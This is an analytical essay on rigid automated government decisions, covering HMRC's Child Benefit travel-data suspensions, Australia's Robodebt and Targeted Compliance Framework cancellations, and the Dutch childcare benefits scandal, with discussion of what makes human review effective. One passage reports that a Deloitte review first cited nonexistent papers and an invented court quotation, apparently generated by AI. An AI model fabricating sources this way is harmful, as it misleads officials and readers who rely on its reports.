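# Rigid automated decisions in public services, and whether human review corrects them

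## What goes wrong when rules and scores decide, and what human review is for

Governments decide who receives a benefit, a care package or a visit from a fraud investigator by applying general rules to individual records, and they now use software for much of this. In the simplest systems, programmers turn a legal rule into code, so that a payment stops when a date passes or an income crosses a threshold. Other systems calculate a risk score, a number that ranks people by how closely their records resemble those of, say, past fraudsters. Some agencies have begun to use language models. The usual safeguard is review by an official, who may have to approve a result before it takes effect (engineers call this a human in the loop) or may reconsider it when someone complains. The official has discretion if the law lets them choose an outcome based on the particular case.

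How much a human reviewer can help depends on what went wrong. A British case from 2025 is a useful first example because auditors have since examined it in detail.

### Child Benefit and the travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. The weekly payment for a first child is £27.05 in 2026-27. Broadly, parents qualify if they live in the UK and are responsible for a child. They have to report a move abroad themselves, and HMRC may have no contact with them between the child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Some emigrate and keep receiving the money. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office, which holds airlines' passenger records, to identify claimants who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the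 UK's public spending watchdog, describes what followed.

Both departments knew the limits of the data. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who booked but never flew. Because HMRC used only flight records, anyone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have emigrated. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that claimants still had jobs in the UK. That check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants, asked them for proof of residence, and judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC considered the pilot a success and took the result as support for stopping payments before asking for proof, but 1,411 of the families who lost payments were entitled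 to them.

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full rollout in August 2025, but they were not available in time and temporary staff took their place. Reading PAYE records takes some judgement, because an occupational pension is not a job and a company director's salary is weak evidence of where the director lives. HMRC thought the check too complicated for newcomers and moved it to the end of the process. The period the Home Office searched also grew from one year to five, which HMRC noticed only later. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Those with travel to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

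O'Carroll (2025), in *Families criticise the cost of fixing errors over child benefit*, describes a mother whose family never boarded their flight to Italy because one of the children had an epileptic seizure at the gate. About 16 months later, HMRC stopped child benefit for all three children on the basis of a one-way flight. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes another mother, who was in hospital with sepsis when the data showed her on a flight. Some enquiries concerned children born after the supposed absence.

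In September 2026, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave Parliament's Treasury Committee a nearly final count of about 14,400 eligible claimants, about 9,300 (39%) ineligible claimants and 100 open cases. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, 744 of 826 proved eligible. A higher national figure of 17,048 is still in circulation. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reported Marks's statement to MPs that this many people had their payments back by the end of December. In March, Marks explained in *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) that HMRC had since discovered its early counts included cases it had assessed but never opened. The corrected December total is 12,800.

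Even the corrected numbers are uncertain. After calls from claimants increased, HMRC let people confirm their residence by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not have been entitled. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been entitled.

The missing check would have prevented only part of the harm. When HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, it cleared 5,327 people, fewer than four in ten of those who turned out to be eligible, partly because PAYE does not cover the self-employed. To protect the remaining families, HMRC needed to keep paying them while their eligibility was in question. Since March 2026, it has asked families first and suspended payments only if they do not reply within a month.

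Accounts also differ on who decided. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, since a member of staff made each suspension by hand. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes the harm to a malfunctioning AI system. Both descriptions can be true, because a person made every suspension but did so without the check most likely to contradict the match.

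### Four faults

The Child Benefit decisions went wrong mainly because they relied on incorrect facts. Other failures look the same to the claimant but need quite different remedies. An invented case helps to separate them. A country pays a child allowance to resident parents and stops paying once they have been abroad for eight weeks. A mother, Ana, flies out with her daughter to visit her own parents.

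Suppose first that Ana comes home by ferry after three weeks, but the agency has a record only of her outward flight and stops her allowance. The problem is the agency's facts, not its rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on wrong facts, because it estimated people's fortnightly earnings from annual averages. Better data would fix the problem, and so would an official with access to a school register.

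Now suppose that Ana falls ill and spends ten weeks in a hospital abroad, but keeps her job, her flat and her daughter's school place at home. The eight-week limit is meant to distinguish residents from emigrants, and Ana has not emigrated. Stopping her allowance is algorithmic dogmatism, which means applying a coded rule or score to a case where doing so defeats the rule's purpose. More data will not help, because the agency already knows correctly how long she was away. Someone needs the authority to make an exception to the limit.

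Suppose instead that the agency drops the limit and calculates a probability of emigration from flights, bank transfers and changes of address. Ana scores 0.9. Every input is accurate, and nine in ten people with her score really have emigrated, but the score doesn't include the hospital's letter, which settles her case. Even if the calculation is correct, an official who treats the 0.9 as the answer commits the error of hyper-rationalism, which is treating what a system can measure and calculate as everything relevant to a decision.

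Finally, suppose the legislature debated travellers who fall ill and voted to end their allowance anyway, to save money. The law then requires stopping Ana's payment, and a reviewer who checks the facts and the wording will find nothing to correct. The rule is harsh but was applied as written, so the remedy must come from the legislature, a court, or a clause that allows exceptions for hardship.

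Whether a case is dogmatism or mere harshness depends on the rule's purpose, which people disagree about. A finance minister might argue that the eight-week limit was always partly meant to keep administrative costs down, and that the savings justify a few cases like Ana's. Settling the argument requires looking at the statute, its history and its existing exceptions, because inspecting the code is not enough.

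The same scheme can have more than one of these faults. HMRC's errors were factual, but its managers monitored the number of non-compliant claims and the losses prevented, and had no direct measure of what claimants went through. The National Audit Office found that HMRC could not even calculate how long eligible families had waited on average to get their money back. This was a minor example of hyper-rationalism in how the scheme was managed, whether or not the software had the same fault.

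"Algorithmic dogmatism" and "hyper-rationalism" are descriptive labels for things people noticed long before computers, and neither is an established technical term. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as administration by calculable rules and without regard for persons, and thought this made it both efficient and inhumane. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because they have too little time for all their cases and must choose how to treat each one. Software moves many of those choices away from front-line staff but does not eliminate them. At HMRC, operations staff, analysts and policy staff made the most important choice at a workshop in May 2025, when they decided to remove the early PAYE check.

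*Playing by the Rules* (1991), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, gives a precise account of dogmatism. Any rule stated in general terms will cover some cases that its purpose does not, or miss some that it does. The eight-week limit applies to Ana while she is in hospital, but not to a parent who has moved to Spain and flies back every seventh week. Schauer did not think officials should drop a rule whenever this happens, because a rule that always gave way in such cases would give them no reason to do anything they would not have done without it.

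Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, trace hyper-rationalism to the anthropologist James Scott's account of how states simplify a society in order to measure it, and to the lawyer Laurence Tribe's warning in 1971 that easily quantified variables could "dwarf those that are harder to measure". Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, concede that machine learning, with its thousands of inputs, discards less information than paper files did and can sort people into much narrower categories, but those categories are harder to see. Anyone with a map could find the neighbourhoods where American lenders refused to lend, while a borrower with a poor credit score has much less evidence of how they were classified.

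### The case for rigidity, and the case for judgement

A rule that officials apply in the same way to everyone protects the people they dislike. This is the best thing about rigidity, and critics of automation tend to pass over it. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that a digital system should be compared with the human process it would replace, including that process's failures of memory, fatigue, racial prejudice and groupthink. Human processes can also be slow, and a slow decision about a benefit can do as much damage as a wrong one. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, their shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, reports that in early 2022 the US tax service had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and hoped to hire up to 10,000 people to work through it.

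They conclude that an agency should automate a task only if it can specify the goal precisely, has relevant and current data, and can demonstrate an improvement on existing practice. The travel-data scheme met part of that test, since the pilot found ineligible claims at a higher rate than HMRC's other enquiries did. HMRC also had a reasonable case for the scheme, because the alternative was to make all claimants reconfirm their eligibility periodically. That would have troubled millions of families, whereas HMRC expected the travel data to lead it to about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. But a passenger list is poor evidence of where someone lives, and a comparison of detection rates leaves out what happened to the people HMRC suspended by mistake.

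The case for human judgement is that people are owed individual justice, which Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparison to or generalisation from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgement can serve it. That seems right at least about scores, which generalise from past cases by construction, however accurate they are. Binns also sees two difficulties with human review. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and agencies may ration it unevenly. For example, articulate claimants might reach an official who listens while others get only the automated decision.

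Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some high-stakes decisions call for a human even where the machine would reach the same conclusion, because the person affected deserves someone who appreciates what is at stake and takes responsibility for it. If Susienka is right, human review can have a value that counting errors would not measure. The argument does not show whether review stops wrongful decisions, which is the reason most public agencies give for having it.

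Solove and Matsumi doubt what they call the "Better Together Argument", the idea that machines can supply consistency while people supply judgement. They cite a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed a judge to use a commercial score for the risk of reoffending on the ground that it gave the judge "more complete information". The court required warnings about the score's limitations, but when researchers later gave the same warnings to experimental participants, the warnings had no significant effect on their decisions. An official may also have to give a lengthy justification for departing from a score, but none for agreeing with it. Consistency and judgement also conflict, because every exception for a deserving case makes decisions less consistent. The policy scholar Ben Green finds that most rules on human oversight leave this conflict unresolved.

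Much of the worry about human review concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that this bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because a sensible person with other work to do will stop checking something that is nearly always right. The reviewer can then miss the rare error.

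I would put it too strongly to say that this evidence rules out a successful combination.

Operators sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, as Sterz and colleagues also report, and a few changes to the work seem to help, such as having reviewers form their own view of a case before they see the output. Solove and Matsumi have shown that adding a person does not guarantee that mistakes get caught. Whether a reviewer helps in a given agency depends on their place in the process and what they can do there.

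### Where review happens

Review before a decision can prevent harm altogether. The PAYE check in the pilot was a review of this kind, and because of it 527 people never learned that they had been under suspicion. Review before a decision is also the easiest kind to cut, since it takes staff time on every case and nobody sees the harm it prevents.

Review on appeal starts only after the decision, and usually only if the affected person asks. Child Benefit claimants could request a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at its own decision again, and could then appeal. Such a review can consider evidence the agency never had. But by then the family has already gone without the money, and compensation may be small. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Appeals and complaints are also a poor way to detect widespread errors. HMRC noted that complaints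 about Child Benefit as a whole had not increased in the autumn of 2025, when thousands of eligible families were without their payments.

A humanitarian module is any part of a decision system that exists to catch hardship, such as a hardship clause, a vulnerability flag, a check on whether someone can meet a demand, or a route for exceptional circumstances. It can operate before or after a decision. Unlike the other protections, it can help someone even when the decision is correct, so only it could help Ana under the harsh statute. HMRC had a limited module, some discretion to accept late requests for reconsideration in exceptional circumstances, but this did not help parents who needed the money in the meantime. A module also works only if someone notices the hardship and acts on it.

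### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues give the clearest account of when oversight works. They take its main aim to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. First, the overseer must have causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Second, the overseer must have epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would change. Third, the overseer must have self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can destroy. Fourth, the overseer must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university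 admissions may meet the other three conditions and use the role to do harm.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. An official who lacks the power or knowledge to change a result is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if their name is on the letter.

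Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. The conditions can still be turned into questions about any actual scheme.

| Condition | Plain question | Child Benefit, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Could the reviewer change the result before it did harm? | Staff made each suspension by hand, but the process called for suspension as soon as an enquiry opened |
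| Epistemic access | Did the reviewer have evidence that could show the result to be wrong, and know how to read it? | HMRC had postponed the employment check because temporary staff lacked the experience to do it |
| Self-control | Did the reviewer have the time, attention and freedom to reach an independent view? | New enquiries rose from a few hundred a week to as many as 5,200; the time available for each is unclear |
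| Fitting intentions | Did the job direct the reviewer towards preventing harm, or towards something else? | HMRC tracked non-compliance and losses prevented, with no direct measure of claimants' experience |

The conditions can affect one another. In an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. These self-reports do not establish that the participants without a choice knew less, but they suggest that reviewers may become less engaged when an agency takes away their power. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making oversight a job with some autonomy, stimulation and a clear purpose, but acknowledges that no design can exclude a reviewer with bad intentions.

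Agencies more often publish a simpler number, the override rate, which is the share of a system's results that reviewers change. A rate of 2% could mean that the system is nearly always right or that reviewers have stopped checking, and a high rate could reflect careful correction or prejudice. To tell which, one needs evidence other than the reviewers' decisions about which results were wrong. In the Child Benefit case, that evidence came largely from claimants, who made more than 22,500 telephone calls between August 2025 and February 2026.

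## Robodebt and the cancelled job-seeker payments in Australia

HMRC's staff made each suspension by hand, but Australia had already left most of that work to software in a debt-recovery scheme commonly known as Robodebt, which became the country's best-known failure of automated government. The Department of Human Services, which paid the country's benefits and is now Services Australia, started the scheme in 2015. It aimed to recover overpayments from as far back as the 2010-11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator's summary of a later public inquiry.

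### How averaging created debts

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, so claimants report their earnings every two weeks. Robodebt compared these reports with tax office records, which show the total each employer paid a person over the year. If the tax office's total was higher than the earnings a person had declared while claiming, the department sent a letter asking them to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could no longer find payslips from years before, the software divided their annual pay evenly across the year's fortnights and recalculated the benefit as if they had earned that amount in each one. The department then demanded the difference in benefit as a debt.

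A creditor normally has to show that a debt exists. Under Robodebt, a mismatch between two databases was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. In a case study of the scheme, Clarke describes people having to "prosecute their innocence".

An example with a simplified benefit shows how the arithmetic goes wrong. Leo earns $2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for 13 fortnights, a total of $26,000. He then loses the job and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Leo has no earnings to declare while he is claiming, so he correctly receives the full $550 each fortnight.

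Averaging divides his $26,000 by 26 and assigns him $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he was out of work. That is $900 over the threshold, which would reduce his benefit by $450 and leave him with $100. Over the 13 fortnights of his claim, the false debt is

13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850.

Leo received $7,150 in benefit and owes nothing, but the department would ask him to return more than four-fifths of it.

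Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay was the same all year, and few people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year have such steady pay. It can also miss a real overpayment. Suppose Leo had claimed all year and concealed one fortnight's pay of $2,600. Averaging would have assigned him $100 a fortnight, the most he may earn without a deduction, so no debt would have appeared.

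### The checks that Robodebt removed

Leo's case is missing the dates he worked, which are easy to find in his employer's payroll records. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated a mismatch and could obtain these records from the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, an automated system that went online in September 2016 replaced this manual auditing and was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that taking people out of the process allowed the department to raise as many debts in a week as it had previously raised in a year. An officer who telephones employers cannot work at that speed, so the department could not have kept this check at the volume it wanted.

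However, the scheme always involved some staff. BTW Media distinguishes a manual version, which began in 2015, from the online version of 2016 and from later versions that brought more staff back. The problem continued after they returned because the department still treated averages as sufficient proof, and an official who applies the same formula as the software will reach the same wrong answer. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averages alone.

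Appeals did not end the Robodebt scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending letters to other people. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that legal advice given in November 2014, before the scheme began, was that averaging did not accord with the law.

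In August 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. By then the government had repaid about 400,000 people, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to the final report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The inquiry described the scheme's business rules as "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Holmes also concluded that removing people from the process at the outset was a key factor in the harm.

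The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a consistent legal framework, a clear path to review and a body with the power to audit the systems. It also said agencies should explain in plain language how the automation works and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It did not recommend that a person approve every automated decision.

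Some of the other recommendations would do more for a claimant who cannot cope with an official letter. Services Australia should record anything likely to affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance check. It should stop vulnerability flags from expiring automatically, and staff should speak to the person before removing one. It should also stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. Because the tribunal's rulings had changed so little, the agency should have a system for telling senior officials about legally significant cases.

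The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and undertook to consider both the legal framework and the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In its formal response, published in November 2023, the government spoke of putting humans back at the centre of human services. At the time, government software was still cancelling unemployment benefits in cases where the law required someone to consider the claimant's circumstances first.

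### A penalty system with safeguards

The software was part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, while Robodebt was still running. The framework penalises job seekers who miss their "mutual obligations", the tasks they must do in return for benefits, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy. Contracted organisations called providers set most people's tasks and report failures, and Services Australia decides on financial penalties.

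Unlike Robodebt, the framework had protections for vulnerable people from the start. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), part of its review commissioned by the employment department, describes the framework's three zones. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit and enters the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider holds a capability interview to find out whether the tasks suit the person and whether something in their life prevents them from complying. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia asks similar questions in a capability assessment. Anyone found "not capable" at either stage returns to the Green Zone.

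Anyone found capable at the second check enters the Penalty Zone. There, a person loses one week's benefit for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, the benefit is cancelled, and the person goes four weeks without payments and has to apply again. Before imposing each penalty, an official at Services Australia investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

These checks are a humanitarian module in the sense used above, and they matter because claimants have little money to spare. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman's 2025 report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, gives ordinary benefit rates of about $715 to $837 a fortnight, compared with an estimated poverty line of $978 for a single adult.

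### What the capability checks found and missed

Between July and September 2024, Services Australia carried out 3,820 capability assessments of people who had providers and found 51% of them not capable of meeting their requirements, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The assessments kept about 1,950 people out of the Penalty Zone after they had collected enough demerits to face it.

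The same figure suggests failings at the earlier stages. Providers had set tasks that half of these people could not do, and would usually have interviewed them two demerits earlier. Services Australia objected when a draft of the Ombudsman's findings treated the 51% as a rate of overturned decisions, because an assessment considers what the person can do now and does not review the provider's decision. The objection is fair, since some people will have fallen ill or lost their homes in the meantime. But in about 60% of the "not capable" cases, the main reason was information the person had newly disclosed, and at least some of it could probably have been found earlier.

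The assessment's main weakness is that it depends on what people disclose. The Ombudsman's staff observed interviews and found that providers' notes were often minimal and generic. In the examples they reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well the person could argue their own case and whether they were willing to describe their troubles to an official they had never dealt with. Services Australia tells officers in its guidance to decide on the day from the available evidence and not to delay unnecessarily by looking for more, and no one can appeal the result.

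There is no official figure for how many people the assessments wrongly passed as capable. The makeup of the group whose payments the government later cancelled is some cause for concern, since nearly all of them should have passed an assessment first. About 24% had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment. First Nations people made up 46% of the group, but averaged 16% of those using provider services over a similar period. A recorded vulnerability does not prove that someone was unable to attend an appointment, and the 46% could partly reflect how providers handed out demerits in the first place. Still, a check designed to protect vulnerable people should probably have kept more of them from losing their payments.

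The provider's interview was an even weaker check. In early 2024 the employment department reviewed a set of these interviews and found that in 54% the provider had not followed the correct procedure for updating the person's requirements after finding them not capable of meeting them. If the requirements aren't updated, an unsuitable task can stay in the person's plan.

From 2018 until a repair in June 2024, a software fault put 88 people into the Penalty Zone without the protection of a completed capability assessment. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) identifies a more basic problem with the system's markers for complex cases. These markers could reduce the tasks a person had to do, but they did not limit the penalties for missing them.

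### From "must" to "may"

Until 8 April 2022, the Social Security (Administration) Act gave officials no choice about the final penalty. If a person in the Penalty Zone had persistently missed obligations without a reasonable excuse, the head of the department "must" impose the reduction or cancellation that the rules prescribed. Parliament changed "must" to "may" with effect from that date.

After the change, an official who decided that a person had no reasonable excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The explanatory memorandum, in which a government explains its bill to Parliament, gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person has broken the rule and may have no good excuse, but they have still attended, which is the purpose of the rule.

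The software cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, it was applying a harsh rule as Parliament had written it. After that, the same code produced unlawful decisions.

The department made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, before it stopped on 4 July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives a figure of 9,642 people, a misreading of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's text, in which the small "2" after 964 refers to a footnote.

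### Why staff did not use the discretion

The officials investigated the failures that providers reported rather than following a computer's advice, so automation bias does not explain the cancellations. They knew they could reject a reported failure, and between April 2022 and July 2024 they rejected 27% of 18,170 reported failures, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, for instance when someone had turned up at the wrong time. In 7% of the rejected cases there had been no failure at all.

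Officials did not know they could also consider whether a penalty was appropriate. The Ombudsman found that the agencies had not changed their procedures or software to reflect this new discretion. An official who found no excuse recorded the failure, and the system had no step for considering the penalty itself. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for human oversight, the official lacked both epistemic access to the choice and the causal power to act on it. A conscientious official who wanted to spare someone could still have accepted a doubtful excuse, but that would have meant stretching the test for excuses to make up for the missing step.

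The cause goes back to 2021, when the employment department was preparing the bill. Its policy staff wanted the law to support existing practice and expected it to stay the same. They assumed the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would require, and gave no advice on how it would affect automated cancellations. The department later said the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions".

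In April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and told the department it was "critically important" for them to meet. They met within days, and the department then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia had analysed the question or raised it again, and the bill went to Parliament a month later.

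In February 2025 the department still maintained that the amendment had only been intended to reflect existing practice. This argument had some support in the explanatory memorandum, which said that no change in processes was expected, and one purpose of the amendment was to help officials restore a payment quickly when a good excuse emerged soon after a penalty. But the memorandum also mentioned cases where a penalty would be "otherwise not the appropriate response", and the Act set no limit on what an official could consider. The Ombudsman concluded that Parliament had created a broad discretion and that cancelling payments without using it was contrary to law.

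The agencies' quality checks were unlikely to find the mistake. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that departed from legislation and policy, but they shared the general belief that the automatic cancellations complied with both. The department tested its software against business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that anyone had tested those rules against the Act.

Deloitte found the same gap on the technical side. The department supplied documents listing more than 370 business rules, many of which it had not linked to any legal basis. It could not produce any record of people making the discretionary decisions that the Act reserves for the head of the department (the Secretary) or someone acting on their behalf. Staff had to work backwards from the software to find out why the system had penalised a particular person. Deloitte also compared the framework with arrangements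 in New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that all four rely less on automation, and that any automation they use is mostly for analysis rather than enforcement.

Deloitte's report needs to be read with some care because its first published version cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, both apparently produced by AI. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, pointed out the errors, and Paoli (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about US$290,000. According to the corrected version of September 2025, the changes did not affect the findings. The Ombudsman separately reached the most important finding, that the system did not follow the law, and the department has accepted that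 its decisions and software did not properly reflect the law.

Deloitte's calculation that the detected error rate was below 0.01% is much less convincing. It was based on 1,326 people harmed by software defects over about five years and a caseload of more than 640,000 a month. The 1,326 do not include the 964 people whose payments the government cancelled unlawfully. Most people in the caseload were also never at risk from these defects, which affected entry to the Penalty Zone and the time people spent there. Only 6,895 people received a financial penalty in 2023-24. For the power to cancel payments after a third failure, the relevant error rate is 100%, because all 985 decisions were unlawful.

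### Ten months to stop, and 45 cancellations afterwards

In September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission's report on Robodebt, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped at the first warning, but had no doubt that it should have stopped once the draft advice arrived. By continuing the cancellations, the department left job seekers to bear the risk that its decisions were unlawful.

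The department first mentioned the pause publicly in a data release in late November 2024, and told the Ombudsman the same week. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their payments might be cancelled if they missed another obligation.

A separate power allows cancellation when someone whose payment is on hold does not "reconnect" within four weeks, for example by attending a new appointment. The Secretary ordered a pause in these cancellations too, on 24 September 2024, but the software cancelled the payments of 45 more people between October and December. The front-line officials had lacked a way to use their discretion. Sterz and colleagues would call the Secretary's power to pause cancellations a pseudo-option, because the head of the department had full authority to give the order and it still did not stop the system.

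In the 2022 Act, Parliament also tried to prevent such problems by requiring the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, freedom from bias and accessibility in digital employment services. The department drafted a framework but postponed it after the Royal Commission reported, so that it would fit the government's wider work on automated decisions. By August 2025 the framework was still not in place. The Ombudsman said the department could have adopted one and revised it later.

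### Compensation, and the suspensions that continue

The department began writing to the 964 people in June 2025. It decided to compensate those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended a total of $936,125 in compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of $872,964. The average was a little over $1,400, about equal to the four weeks of benefit they had lost. These are the latest figures in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second investigation.

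The payments are also the best available evidence of whether the discretion would have prevented harm. The department later judged that about two-thirds of the people affected should probably not have lost their money. That estimate may be too high, because the reviewers were working under public criticism and may have been more generous than an official would have been in 2022. But the remaining third includes many people whose cases the department had too little information to decide.

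Originally, 361 people were in that position. The department asked them for more information, in some cases more than three years after the event, and 54 replied. It accepted 37 of their claims, then checked its own records again and found 11 more people to compensate. Since about two-thirds of the replies succeeded, some of the people who never replied would probably have qualified too, although those with stronger cases may have been more likely to answer.

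The Ombudsman judged the process neither fair nor reasonable. The first letter did not tell people when or why their payments had been cancelled. Anyone who wanted compensation for further losses, such as a penalty for missing a rent payment, had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by December. The scheme was meant to correct a failure to consider people's circumstances, but it again relied on people to describe those circumstances unprompted.

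In August 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted all the first investigation's recommendations, including a commitment not to resume these cancellations until they comply with the law (*Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). By then it had also paused reductions for repeated failures and cancellations for refusing or losing a job. In December it accepted the second set of recommendations as far as they concerned the department (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). The Point (2026) reports that the government's response includes more staff for Services Australia. In the same article, Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, objects that the extra staff will do nothing about the payments that providers put on hold.

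Those holds, or suspensions, affect far more people than cancellation did. In 2023-24 providers issued about 1.37 million of them to 734,000 job seekers. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Vague and incoherent*, reports that suspension notices rose from 504,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to 618,000 in the third. It also publishes an account by Kelly Hammond, whose provider suspended her payment while she was in a psychiatric hospital with psychosis. Hammond says she had to leave the hospital for an appointment at the provider's office to get the money back.

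Suspensions are temporary and people usually recover the money, which is presumably why they have attracted less legal attention. But in the Penalty Zone, a suspension takes effect immediately, before anyone at Services Australia has investigated. Officials later rejected about 4,900 of the failures that providers reported there, though some of these may have involved the same person. In most of those cases, the payment had probably already stopped while the person waited to explain. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review this practice and ideally give people five working days to respond before suspending their payments, as they already do in the other two zones. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying that the decision belongs to the employment department.

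## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its hardship clause

For eight years, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands accepted that childcare benefit officials lacked the kind of discretion that Services Australia's officials had without knowing it. The benefits office demanded tens of thousands of euros back from some families, and a missing signature or a late payment could be enough to trigger the demand. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair a month later. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

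A discriminatory algorithm chose which applications officials would check. The officials then decided whether anything was wrong, although many accounts say a racist algorithm accused innocent parents of fraud. A strict reading of the law determined how much the family had to repay. That reading caused most of the financial damage, and officials could have applied it without a computer.

### How a small gap became a large debt

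Dutch parents who work or study can claim an allowance towards the cost of registered childcare. Toeslagen ("allowances"), a division of the tax authority, pays it in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends. The allowance covers up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes, and parents must pay the rest. The law did not specify what happened to parents who paid only part of their share. Toeslagen decided that anyone who could not prove they had paid the full cost had no right to any allowance for that year, a rule that became known as the all-or-nothing line.

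Suppose that care costs €12,000 and the parents receive an allowance of €10,000. Their own share is €2,000, but they can prove only €1,500 of it, so they have accounted for €11,500 in total. A proportional rule would apply the same rate of allowance to the amount they can prove:

€11,500 × (€10,000 ÷ €12,000) = €9,583.

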